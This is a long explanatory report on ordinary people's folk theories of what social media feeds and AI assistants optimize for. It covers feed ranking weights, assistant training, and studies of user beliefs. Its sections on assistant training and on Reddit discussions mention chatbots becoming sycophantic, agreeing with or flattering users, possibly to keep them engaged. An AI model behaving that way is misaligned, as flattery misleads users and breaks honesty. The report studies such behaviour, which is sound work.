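# What ordinary people think algorithms optimize for, and whether it makes them demand alignment

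## What is a folk theory of an algorithm's objective?

A folk theory of an algorithm is an informal, often incomplete belief that a person uses to explain how software works or why a company built it that way. Two examples are "this app shows me whatever will keep me scrolling" and "the chatbot agrees with me so that I'll come back." Both are beliefs about an objective, meaning whatever the makers of a system built or trained it to maximize. Users almost never see an objective written down, so they infer it from what appears on the screen and from what friends and journalists tell them.

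This section concerns two kinds of system, feeds and assistants. A feed is the stream of posts or videos that an algorithm selects and orders for each user of a platform such as Facebook, TikTok or X. An assistant is a chatbot or agent built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson (2025) says that close to 70% of American adults use some kind of social media, and thinks most users have "next to no idea" how the feeds work. People usually form theories even about things they don't understand, but judging those theories requires knowing roughly what the systems do.

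### How a feed ranks posts

Feeds have a reputation as black boxes too complicated to explain. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, thinks the reputation undeserved, and the core of the calculation is indeed short. A rough first filter cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates. For each candidate, a machine-learned model predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on, going by how similar users responded to similar posts. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, and the posts with the highest totals go to the top. In symbols, where P is a predicted probability and w is a weight:

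score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(share) × P(share) + …

The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights. Some weights are negative, so a high chance that a user will mute the author lowers a post's ranking. X's version adds up about sixty such terms, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code that X published in August 2026.

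A toy example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a platform counts only likes and replies, gives a like a weight of 1, and has two posts to rank for one user. She will quite possibly like the first, a friend's holiday photo, but probably won't reply to it. She is unlikely to like the second, a political argument, but might well reply to it.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 2 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
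|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Political argument | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.65 |

With the lower weight the photo comes first, and with the higher one the argument does. The tipping point is a reply weight of 3.75. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same throughout; somebody at the company changed one number. (The chances in the table are much too high for real life. On most platforms, Narayanan notes, people engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them.)

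A weight of 10 on replies multiplies the chance that this viewer will reply, not the number of replies the post has already collected, so it doesn't mean "one reply is worth ten likes." Rare actions also need large weights to affect the total at all.

Facebook's ranking formula was a real version of the toy example. From 2018 it gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2019 the company realized that viral posts were much more likely than others to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Narayanan, who pieced this together from documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, thinks the old weight was a likely cause of the problem. He doubts that the cut fixed it, because comments kept a high weight and divisive posts attract comments.

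### How companies train an assistant

An assistant has no table of weights like this. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes a large amount of text, broken into short chunks, until it can predict the most likely next word in a sequence. It learns grammar and many facts this way, but it does not yet have any particular tendency to answer questions well, because this stage trains it only to predict text.

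Post-training supplies the rest. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model on those choices to score new answers, then adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Other rewards need no human rater. A program can check whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct, and another AI model can judge answers. TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026), a trade explainer, describes a procedure in which the model first criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and a separate model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles. Anthropic argued in *Claude's Constitution*, an early post about this approach, that written principles make a model's values easier to understand and adjust than values it absorbs implicitly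 from large-scale human feedback.

The word "objective" has a slightly looser meaning for an assistant than for a feed. A feed computes its score whenever somebody opens the app. An assistant does not normally calculate a reward before it answers. Training has already shaped its behavior, which may not match exactly what the training rewarded. Someone who asks what ChatGPT is "optimized for" is therefore asking how it was trained, and the answer is only a guide to what it will do now.

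Both optimize for proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what designers or users want. A platform may want advertising revenue, contented users who come back, and perhaps some civic benefit, but none of these helps an algorithm decide which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement does, because likes, replies, shares and viewing time are recorded for every post straight away. Similarly, assistant developers cannot measure at scale whether an answer benefited someone, but they can record whether a rater approved of it.

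A proxy can fail to track what it is meant to measure. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. This led to many clickbait thumbnails, so YouTube switched to watch time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users of Twitter (now X) did not prefer the political tweets that its engagement-based algorithm picked for them. Training AI assistants on approval can make them sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with or flatter users without good reason.

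### Folk theories and mental models

The idea of a folk theory is older than these products. In one of the best-known studies, *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about their thermostats. He used "folk" for beliefs that a social group shares and that people learn from everyday experience or from each other, and "theory" because such beliefs use abstractions that cover many situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour.

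Kempton found two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature of the room and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat flows. One interviewee, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared turning the dial to stepping on the gas pedal. When Bill was cold, he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of warm air quickly, then turn it back down.

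Engineers side with the feedback theory. These furnaces run at one constant rate, so a higher setting makes them run longer but no hotter. Still, Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held at least part of the valve theory. His evidence was thin, coming from 12 people in his own detailed interviews, residents of 38 houses in Wales and 43 students in Massachusetts.

The valve theory works well even though it is wrong. It correctly predicts that higher settings burn more fuel, though the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. Someone who believed it would also have avoided a mistake made by one woman's husband, who reasoned from the accepted feedback theory. He concluded that turning the heat down at night saves nothing, because the furnace must work so hard to warm everything up again in the morning.

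A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, judged by how well it predicts what the system will do. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that a person can have a good mental model of a refrigerator's controls without knowing the thermodynamics of refrigeration. Bill's mental model predicts fuel bills well but is poor at predicting how fast the furnace heats. Folk theories are broader and may include beliefs about what the builders wanted. Successful prediction can't settle whether those beliefs are right, since someone could predict perfectly which videos will appear next and still be wrong about why the company wants them there.

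Researchers do not use the term "folk theory" consistently. DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *The Algorithm and the User*, collected four definitions from work on human-computer interaction. All four treat a folk theory as informal knowledge, but they differ on whether it has to explain causes. Earlier studies had reported that users with little knowledge had a vague sense of the algorithm as a mysterious outside influence. This counts as a folk theory under the looser definitions, but hardly qualifies under those that require a causal explanation. The difference in definitions may explain some of the disagreement between studies about how many users "have a theory".

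How firmly people hold these theories is also unclear. Under questioning, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old ways. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), which is about drivers of semi-autonomous cars, describes folk theories as continuously revised. Both may be right, since a thermostat seldom surprises its owner, while people remember a car braking for no visible reason. Feeds and assistants change often, so people may revise their theories about them more than Kempton saw, but this is a guess.

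Bill also said he was ignorant about thermostats, shortly before giving a complete account of how they work. Survey respondents who answer "don't know" may likewise have a theory.

### Mechanism, objective and motive

A household sets its own thermostat, but a company chooses the objective of a feed or an assistant, so users may have to guess at the company's purpose. A user's theory may include beliefs about how the system works ("it notices which videos I finish"), what it is optimized for ("watch time") and what its owner wants ("money from advertisers"). Studies often group these beliefs together, but they are worth separating because a person can be right about one and wrong about another.

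The three are connected, but inferring one from another can mislead. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a centre for free-speech research at Columbia University, companies tune feeds to session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers. Facebook's stated aim in 2018 was to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands, and the objective it chose was a weighted sum of predicted interactions. If we take the company at its word, a user who concluded from an angry feed that Facebook wanted people angry would have been wrong about its motive but nearly right about what the formula rewarded.

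Narayanan gives a smaller example, advertisements that feature earwax or toenail fungus. He thinks they are much more likely to come from a system that maximizes clicks than from the malice people can easily imagine. In his account, a tiny fraction of people click on disgusting pictures, and the data doesn't show how many others recoil.

Explanations of chatbot flattery show the mixture. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed what Reddit users wrote about ChatGPT. Some blamed training on human ratings, since raters reward answers that agree with them. Many thought that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had deliberately made it flatter people to keep them using it, and one explicitly compared it to social networks. Others blamed users, saying the system had picked up their taste for praise. The first explanation is about an objective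 and the second about a motive, so both could be true. A survey that allowed only one answer would record a disagreement where there may be none.

### From a belief to a demand

Here, alignment means the match between what a system optimizes for and what its users or society want from it. Demand for alignment means what people do to get better-aligned systems. This includes choosing or paying for them, complaining to companies, and supporting rules and candidates, but not complaining to friends.

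A belief about an objective leads to this kind of demand only if a person sees an objective in the system, judges it wrong, holds someone responsible for it, thinks change is possible, and then acts. These five steps are this report's own way of organizing the evidence, and no study found so far follows people through all of them.

There are several reasons people may not demand a change. Someone who thinks a feed is random or broken sees no objective to object to. Others may see an objective and approve of it. About a tenth of those Reddit discussions were positive about ChatGPT's flattery or similar behaviour, and some users said it had really helped them in bad times. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), on manipulative behaviour by chatbots, argues that how users explain the manipulation shapes whether they blame the model, its designers or themselves. People who blame themselves have no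 reason to complain to anyone else, and neither do those who think nothing can change. But companies do sometimes respond to complaints. In 2022 Instagram reversed some changes to its app after an outcry from users.

People don't always act on their folk theories. Bill held the valve theory, believing that turning the dial up high would warm his house faster, but he sometimes refrained because it struck him as sinful. On those days he behaved like someone who held the feedback theory. Behavior that fits a theory may also have another cause. Kempton's records of thermostat settings from 26 houses in New Jersey include one where somebody adjusted the dial at nearly every waking hour, as the valve theory would predict. But he had not interviewed those families, and he admitted that the cause might have been a quarrel over how warm the house should be.

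A voter who distrusts large technology companies may support strict rules for them without having any view about what their algorithms maximize. To attribute a vote to a folk theory, a researcher would have to measure the belief and the vote in the same person, then show that distrust did not cause both.

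## What do people think social media feeds are trying to do?

A decade ago, many Facebook users didn't know that their feed left anything out, so they couldn't have a view about what the selection was for. Researchers therefore started by asking whether people knew the algorithm existed.

### Knowing that something selects the posts

In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, all but one of whom used Facebook every day. To test indirectly whether participants knew that Facebook filtered posts, the researchers asked them to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public story, then asked whether it would appear in their own Facebook News Feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) thought it definitely would. When these people missed a friend's post, they attributed it to scrolling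 too fast or visiting too rarely.

The other 15 knew that Facebook filtered the feed, and most had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw some friends much more than others. Seven reasoned that Facebook had too many posts to show them all. Only three had learned about the algorithm from other people or the news. People who had been on Facebook longer or had more friends were not noticeably more likely to know about the filtering, but people who had used Facebook's settings to adjust what they saw were, and all 15 had done so. All seven people who ran a Facebook page or group also knew. Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached, which made them suspect a filter.

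The researchers then used FeedVis, an application they had written, to show everyone what Facebook had been leaving out. The left column showed all the recent posts by a person's friends, and the right column showed only those that had reached the News Feed. The length of the left column shocked many of the 25, one of whom compared it to waking up in *The Matrix*. Eleven discovered that they had misjudged friends, often by assuming that someone whose posts they never saw had stopped posting. The paper's title comes from a woman who had never seen a particular friend's posts and had concluded that they weren't close.

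Nineteen participants were unhappy or angry about the missing posts, and nine thought that Facebook had no right to decide what they saw. Few wondered about the algorithm's objective, but one asked whether Facebook picked what it thought was best for users, and what it based that judgment on.

The anger mostly passed. When participants could overrule the algorithm, they moved 43% of their friends between categories such as "rarely shown" and "mostly shown", but overruled it on only 17% of individual posts. Many of the posts Facebook hid were things like birthday greetings between other people. By the end, 21 of the 40 participants had come to appreciate the filtering. Two to six months later, 30 people answered a follow-up email, and 24 of them were at least as satisfied with the News Feed as before. Twenty-one of the 30 said they had started trying to steer it, for instance by liking posts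 more selectively or sorting by "Most Recent". But the woman who had misjudged her friendship quit Facebook because she felt that it had lied to her.

Repeating the Sarah test now would not be useful, because feeds no longer consist mainly of friends' posts. For *Revealed*, the British think tank IPPR had pollsters ask 1,000 people in February 2026 to classify the top four posts in the feed they used most. Posts from strangers outnumbered those from friends and family by two to one. People who see that many posts from strangers are unlikely to think their feed is a complete list of their friends' posts.

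More recent surveys therefore ask whether people notice or understand algorithms. In 2025, the consumer group Euroconsumers surveyed 3,351 people in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain, and 42% said they didn't notice algorithms shaping their feeds, according to the Lisbon Council, a think tank. In an earlier Norwegian survey, described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 41% reported no awareness of algorithms. In Britain, Cybersmile's *Forced Feed* (2026) includes an October 2025 poll of 2,000 people. Forty per cent said they did not understand how social media algorithms work, but 77% knew they could change their feeds by disliking videos or marking them "not interested". In the United States, 53% of Facebook users said they did not understand well why some posts appeared and others didn't, in a Pew Research Center survey reported by Fortune (2018).

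These figures don't form a trend. A person may not notice an algorithm while scrolling but still know it exists, and someone who says "I don't understand it" seems to know that too. Most users probably now know that their feeds respond to what they do, and a large minority feel they know little beyond that.

### What people infer from a missing post

Even in 2015, the result depended on the question. Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray asked Facebook users to write, in their own words, whether their News Feeds showed every post their friends created. According to *Facebook: how do people perceive NewsFeed curation algorithm*, a post on the marketing blog IntoTheMinds, 73% felt that some stories were missing, which seems to contradict the Champaign finding, but only 20% speculated that an algorithm might be responsible. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution, but the gap between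 them is plausible because people can notice that a post is missing without suspecting software.

Rader and Gray sorted the answers into six beliefs, which Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020) summarize in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*. Some people thought nothing selected the posts ("passive consumption"). Others thought their friends had chosen an audience that excluded them ("producer privacy"). Some believed the News Feed wouldn't show them what they preferred unless they intervened ("consumer preferences"), while others blamed it for particular posts they had missed ("missed posts"). Some reasoned from patterns they had noticed in the feed ("violating expectations"), and others guessed that an algorithm was filtering it ("speculating about the algorithms").

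People can't tell from their feed why a post is missing, so they have to guess whom to blame. Someone who thinks a friend has shut her out may feel hurt, but she has no reason to complain to Facebook. Holding the right party responsible is one step between having a belief about the feed and demanding that it change, and many people in both studies had not reached that step.

### Ten theories of the News Feed

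As the participants in Champaign explored FeedVis, they talked about why some posts had got through and others hadn't. Eslami and her colleagues saved these explanations for a second paper. Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016), in *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, report ten folk theories from 40 Facebook users, apparently the same 40, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. Quartz, in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*, listed all ten:

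- Personal Engagement: the more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see.
- Global Popularity: posts that collect many likes and comments reach more people.
- Format: some kinds of post travel further, such as plain text compared with photos or videos.
- Original Content: your own photo reaches more people than one you reshare.
- Narcissus: you see more from people like you, such as members of the same rugby club.
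- Fresh Blood: new friends get a boost.
- Loud and Quiet Friends: people who post constantly crowd out everyone else.
- Control Panel: the feed follows your settings and the posts you have hidden.
- Randomness: Facebook sends out a certain share of each person's posts and picks them by chance.
- Eye of Providence: Facebook is powerful and perceptive, and nobody can really know how it works.

These theories can guide how people use their feeds. One user who held the Personal Engagement theory clicked "like" on posts to be friendly, then hid them so that Facebook wouldn't show more of the same. The paper's title comes from this habit.

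FeedVis contained what the paper calls "seams", visible hints about what the automation was doing, such as the column of posts that Facebook had hidden. Users who saw these hints could quickly develop theories, and they made plans based on them. Still, when the researchers asked how they would get control over their feeds, participants used only two of the ten theories, Personal Engagement and Control Panel. This makes sense, because a user can change her own likes and settings but has very little control over a friend's choice of format. Eight people could think of no way to change anything. One, whom the researchers had asked to get a cousin's story into her feed, said of Facebook, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

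Hints of this sort show people which posts the system kept and which it dropped, so they can guess at the rules of selection. They reveal much less about what Facebook hoped to gain from those rules, and none of the ten theories is about that. Even the Eye of Providence is a belief about how much Facebook can see, not about what it is looking for.

### How the theories form and change

In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues tried to find out where such beliefs come from. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, from the community around one Midwestern university, about whichever of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter each posted to most. They noted every factor that a person thought might affect who saw a post, wrote the factors on cards, and asked the person to arrange them into a picture of how the platform worked. They then added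 cards with factors from earlier research and invited the person to revise the picture.

Nearly everyone (89%) drew on what they saw on the platform itself. One participant had noticed that their brother's Instagram recommendations mixed cats and professional wrestling, and traced the wrestling to a single post featuring John Cena that the brother had liked long before. People also inferred how the feed worked from the platform's controls. Facebook offered a way to see less content of a given type, so one person concluded that the type of content must affect the ranking. Half the participants combined observations like these with information from elsewhere. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the feed, but became confident only when a boyfriend, who had read it on Reddit, said the same.

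Everyone who relied on the platform alone scored above the group's average on a test of web skills, and everyone who relied only on outside information scored below it. The second result is shaky because the percentages imply that it is based on only about three people.

The researchers classed 17 of the 28 theories as malleable and eight as rigid, and could not judge the other three. One participant, who claimed to understand 10 to 20 percent of how Facebook's feed worked, used three times as many factors after seeing the new cards. Another rejected every new card and trusted personal observation. People with rigid theories tended to rely on what they had seen on the platform, so outside explanations may be least likely to change their minds.

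The method may have made people look more flexible than they are. The interviewers told participants that there were no wrong answers, but a participant handed a new card by a researcher may well include it out of politeness. The interviews also don't show whether the revisions lasted. Bill, the thermostat owner in Kempton's study, forgot the better theory he had worked out under questioning.

A few people reasoned from the company's interests. One Instagram user was sure that celebrities and verified accounts appeared near the top because Instagram made money from them. The user's theory also included location and how often people post. One person can therefore hold beliefs about both mechanism and motive, and may use a guess about motive to fill in a part of the mechanism that nobody can observe.

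### Beliefs about purpose

Ytre-Arne and Moe (2020) started instead from what people think algorithms do to them. In *Folk theories of algorithms*, they read open-ended answers from a representative 2019 survey of Norwegians for the good and bad consequences people saw in algorithms across the media. They found five types of theory, in which algorithms are confining (narrowing what people see), practical (helping people find things), reductive (boiling people down to crude categories), intangible (hard to see or grasp) or exploitative (taking advantage of people for someone else's gain). The prevailing emotion was irritation, rather than the resignation earlier writers had expected.

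In *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, Prenga and Horneber (2025) interviewed 20 active Instagram users, found all five types again and added three. Some interviewees saw the algorithm as controllable, meaning that they could influence or manage it. Some saw it as representative, meaning that a feed reveals its owner's interests and identity, and they used other people's feeds to understand those people. Some saw it as influential, meaning that it shapes what people perceive, believe and do.

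Prenga and Horneber argue that the three new types are distinctive of highly personalized social media, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They interviewed only Instagram users, and the extra types may have come from the method, since a long interview gives people more room to elaborate than a survey form does. The "controllable" theory also fits poorly with the British poll from the same year, in which only 36% felt in control of their algorithm. Active users who volunteer to talk about Instagram may well feel more in control of it than most people do.

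Four of the eight types (confining, practical, reductive and influential) are mainly about a feed's effects. A person can find a feed confining, for example, without believing that anyone meant it to be. Of the eight, only "exploitative" clearly implies that someone stands to gain.

Beliefs about the owner are easier to find in studies of YouTube. Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 18 people aged 37 to 60 in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany who watched YouTube but did not make videos. The participants thought that four actors influenced their recommendations: themselves, other users, the algorithm and the company. The researchers say that previous work had not explored the company's role. They also cite a study by Wu and colleagues of people who make YouTube videos, whose income may depend on correctly guessing what the algorithm is trying to do. Some of them pictured it as a drug dealer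 intent on keeping viewers addicted, which comes close to a belief about its objective.

*Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what people think feeds are for. It draws on design workshops held in 2024 with 21 social media users who had anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Two of the resulting theories describe largely unintended harm. In "emotional mismatch", the algorithm can't tell a heavy video from a light one, so it may show either at any time. In "algorithmic leakage", a feed full of mental health content reveals the user's mental health problems to anyone who sees her screen.

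The other two concern purpose, one the company's motive and the other the algorithm's objective. Participants believed that companies knowingly made their algorithms addictive because keeping people on the platform makes money ("corporate intentions"). They also believed that the algorithm used every interaction to increase engagement at the expense of well-being ("engagement abuse"). The second belief is partly right about the objective, since most large platforms do optimize for engagement, as Popowski and colleagues note.

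Some of Milton and colleagues' participants also noticed that engagement is a weak proxy. They complained that platforms record a click or a minute of viewing the same way whether the person enjoyed the video or hated it. They learned this by getting stuck on videos that made them feel worse.

Participants' beliefs about the platforms' motives affected how they reacted to the platforms' attempts to help. Many apps interrupt long sessions to suggest a break. Participants who thought the company wanted them hooked found these messages patronizing, and some got angry. They found similar messages helpful when these came from creators they followed.

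Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reasoned similarly after comparing a feed that maximized engagement with curated alternatives. They thought the engagement-maximizing feed promoted provocative posts because controversy attracts engagement and platforms need revenue. They also suspected that the most active users had too much influence on what everyone else saw. One complained that the feed stripped users of their individuality, which is close to what Ytre-Arne and Moe call reductive.

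Six of these studies name the beliefs they found, 32 in all. The table sorts them into the three kinds from the previous section, plus a fourth for beliefs about effects.

| What the belief is about | Named beliefs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| How the feed works | All ten Facebook theories; all six beliefs about missing posts; previous actions, social media and recommender system; intangible; controllable; representative; emotional mismatch | 23 |
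| What it maximizes | Engagement abuse | 1 |
| What its owner wants | Company policy; exploitative; corporate intentions | 3 |
| What it does to people | Confining; practical; reductive; influential; algorithmic leakage | 5 |

Most of these beliefs concern how the system works, and many of those concern inputs, meaning what the user or somebody else did that caused a post to appear. Some beliefs could be classified differently, but moving a few borderline cases would not remove the imbalance. The numbers count researchers' categories, each of which may cover one person or most of a sample.

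An input theory describes what data a feed uses but leaves its objective open. Someone who says "it shows me what I like" may mean that the feed uses her likes as data, or that its purpose is to please her. A company would look at her likes whether it wanted to please her or to keep her scrolling so that she saw more advertisements. People can therefore hold a detailed and useful input theory for years without having to decide what the feed is for.

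Most of these researchers did not ask people about the feed's objectives, so their findings don't show that people rarely think about them. Rader and Gray asked whether the feed showed every post. Eslami and her colleagues showed people posts that the feed had displayed and posts it had hidden, and asked about the difference. DeVito and colleagues had participants arrange cards with factors on them, which works well for collecting beliefs about inputs but poorly for beliefs about purpose. Milton and colleagues asked how feeds affected people's well-being, and participants talked a great deal about companies and money.

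Users today may also be more suspicious than those in the Facebook studies, which took place before years of bad publicity about social media. But some Twitter users were already protesting the idea of algorithmic ranking in 2016, under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. No study appears to have asked comparable samples the same open question about a feed's purpose in, say, 2015 and 2025, so changes in opinion are hard to separate from changes in what researchers ask.

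### Germany, the United States and India

Few studies compare countries directly. *What is an algorithm?* analyzed open-ended answers from 2,117 social media users in Germany and the United States about what they associated with the algorithms that choose their content. People in both countries broadly understood that algorithms work automatically. Americans gave more cognitive associations than Germans did, roughly meaning what people think an algorithm is, as distinct from behavioral associations about what people do. Neither group saw itself as playing an active part, and Americans used even more passive language than Germans.

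Pranav Malhotra of the University of Michigan found a different attitude in India. For *They have my kundli*, he interviewed 30 urban, upper-middle-class social media users, mostly on Instagram. A kundli is a Hindu astrological birth chart, so the title suggests a platform that knows a person's whole character and future. But many interviewees saw algorithms as clever tools that they could control and use to follow global trends. Others associated algorithms with surveillance, advertising and the power of the platforms. Knowing about algorithms was also a mark of social status. Some interviewees thought that a feed reflects a person's connections with other people as well as individual habits.

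Indian respondents described more control over their feeds than German and American respondents, but this could easily be due to the format of the studies or to social class. The evidence doesn't establish a difference between countries. Malhotra interviewed well-off Indian city dwellers at length, and they were proud of their skill with algorithms, while the Germans and Americans, who came across as bystanders, wrote short survey answers. The Instagram users who described their algorithm as controllable had also given long interviews, and they came from several countries.

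The same caution applies to most of the research on what people think feeds are for. A small interview study can show that a belief exists and how a person reasons from it, and one articulate participant may be enough for that, but it can't show how common the belief is. Even if the sample of 40 had been random, the 62.5% from Champaign would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The researchers matched the sample to the national population on gender, age, race and income, but they recruited in one university town, and more than half of the participants studied or worked at the university. Milton and colleagues deliberately chose people whom feeds were likely to have hurt, so their participants can describe harm well but are probably more suspicious of companies than the average user.

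For *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for the Facebook News Feed and Twitter from 3,375 people. They used two further samples of about 1,500 each to find out which metaphors went together, and treated each cluster as a folk theory. A metaphor can express a view of purpose that a list of ranking factors leaves out. Calling a feed a drug dealer, for example, implies something about what the feed is meant to get from its users. But somebody still has to interpret the metaphor, and a person who uses a vivid one may not take the belief behind it very seriously.

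## How accurate are people's beliefs about feeds?

Most studies of folk theories record what people believe about a feed without testing those beliefs. Popowski and colleagues point out that researchers in this area focus more on how users see a system than on whether users are correct. The beliefs would also have been hard to test. When Facebook users told Eslami and colleagues that new friends got a boost, the researchers had no published ranking rules to compare that with.

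To measure accuracy, researchers need to know both what people believe and what the feed does. It has become easier to find out what the feed does on X, which has published much of its ranking code. For other platforms, researchers can build artificial feeds whose rules they know, or ask people what kinds of post spread and compare their answers with audits of real feeds.

### What feeds are known to optimize

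Twitter (now X) first published part of its ranking code in March 2023. Its scoring model predicted 15 kinds of engagement for every tweet, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page that explains the release. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. The formula also gave a large weight to predicted negative feedback, such as tapping "not interested in this tweet". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* counted this as good news, because users could improve their feeds by teaching the algorithm what they didn't want.

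*What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, notes that this release lacked key parameters and that outsiders had none of the data. The weights also went out of date quickly, as Twitter had already updated the file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute wrote about it.

X has since released much more. According to its May 2026 description of the system, a model based on Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, predicts engagement. X added the working weights on 13 August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). Commentators have followed the numbers since then, including Mick (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*), who reads each release with the help of Claude. The table compares some of the August weights with those he found in early December.

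| What the viewer might do | Weight in August 2026 | Weight in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like the post | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

(A mutual follow is someone the viewer follows who also follows the viewer. Most other replies had a weight of 5 in August.)

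Each weight multiplies a probability, so with the December weights, a 1% chance that a viewer will tap "not interested" cancels out a 79% chance that she will like the post.

X's ranking weights have changed enough since 2023 to affect whether a belief about X is true. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying to it. Under the 2023 weights, the chance of a reply added almost three times as much to the post's score as the chance of a like. Under the August 2026 weights, the two added the same amount, except on original posts by a mutual follow, where the chance of a reply added four times as much. Someone who has believed all along that X favours posts that people argue with was probably more right in 2023 than in 2026.

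*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several adjustments that X makes after calculating the weighted sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a third keeps 43.75%. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75%. X may lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place, and it spreads out similar posts. It can then reorder the posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable ones. X uses a separate set of checks to determine whether a post can appear at all, and 26 of them don't apply if the viewer follows the author.

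Other companies have published less. Meta's *Ranking and content* describes a Facebook system that uses thousands of signals to predict what each user will find most interesting, which is much vaguer than a list of weights. Edelson, with Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, tried to fill in the missing details for Facebook, TikTok, X, Reddit and YouTube by reading dozens of patents, academic papers, leaked documents and company blog posts.

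They found that platforms pursue different kinds of engagement. Some optimize for activity such as commenting and sharing, and others for long, passive viewing. People tend to end an intense experience sooner, whether or not they enjoy it, so a platform like YouTube that maximizes viewing time also tends to recommend calmer material. Someone who believes "it wants engagement" is therefore right about both X and YouTube, but someone who takes that to mean "it wants me angry" would be less accurate about YouTube than about X.

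### Comparing beliefs with the code

Participants in Milton and colleagues' workshops believed that feeds maximize engagement, which is true of X. Many respondents in the British poll believed that marking videos "not interested" changes a feed. That is also true, at least on X, where few of the predictions used to rank posts count for more than the prediction that a user will mark a post this way.

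Some of the ten theories of Facebook's News Feed would mislead an X user today. One was that posts with many likes and comments reach more people, but X's formula has no term for the likes a post has already collected. Those likes may still matter indirectly, since X looks up engagement counts for the posts it considers. Another was that people who post constantly crowd out everyone else, but X partly prevents this by lowering the scores of additional posts from the same author. The people who held these theories were talking about a different platform ten years ago, so the comparison isn't a fair test of their accuracy.

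Beliefs about favouritism are harder to check. Many people suspect that X boosts the posts of its owner, Elon Musk, and Slashdot readers argued about this under *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. One cited an analysis in which views of Musk's posts rose 138% after he endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. Another replied that the endorsement was huge news and would have drawn attention without the algorithm's help. The published code can't settle this because, as several readers pointed out, nobody outside the company can confirm that X runs it.

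*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz HBI, raises a related doubt about partial releases, because it was unclear what part Grok played in choosing posts. Mick found a small example in December. X labels posts that fish for replies, and according to its documentation, predicted replies don't count towards a labelled post's ranking. But the public code doesn't include the last switch in that process, so he could only guess that it was on.

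### Can people work out a feed's rule by watching it?

Popowski and colleagues avoided the problem of secret code by making their own feeds. They recruited 1,250 people in the United States through two online research platforms and assigned each person one of 25 ranking algorithms, with about 50 people per algorithm. Every feed showed real political posts from X with their dates and numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views.

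In the exposure stage, participants studied a ranked feed for at least a minute and tried to work out the algorithm's ranking rule. The feed initially showed six posts that the algorithm ranked very high and six that it ranked very low, and participants could add more. In the training stage, they saw ten pairs of new posts, chose which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher, and learned whether they were right. The test stage had 30 more pairs and no feedback. Participants earned ten cents for every correct answer beyond the fifteenth, which is about how many they would get right by guessing randomly.

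The researchers' theory is that people can predict an algorithm's behaviour if and only if it meets three conditions, however complicated it is inside.

It must be *available*, meaning that the idea behind it comes easily to mind. The number of likes is available because it appears on every post and people expect it to matter. One of the 25 algorithms ranked posts by the proportion of commas in their punctuation, which a computer can easily calculate but hardly anybody would think to look for.

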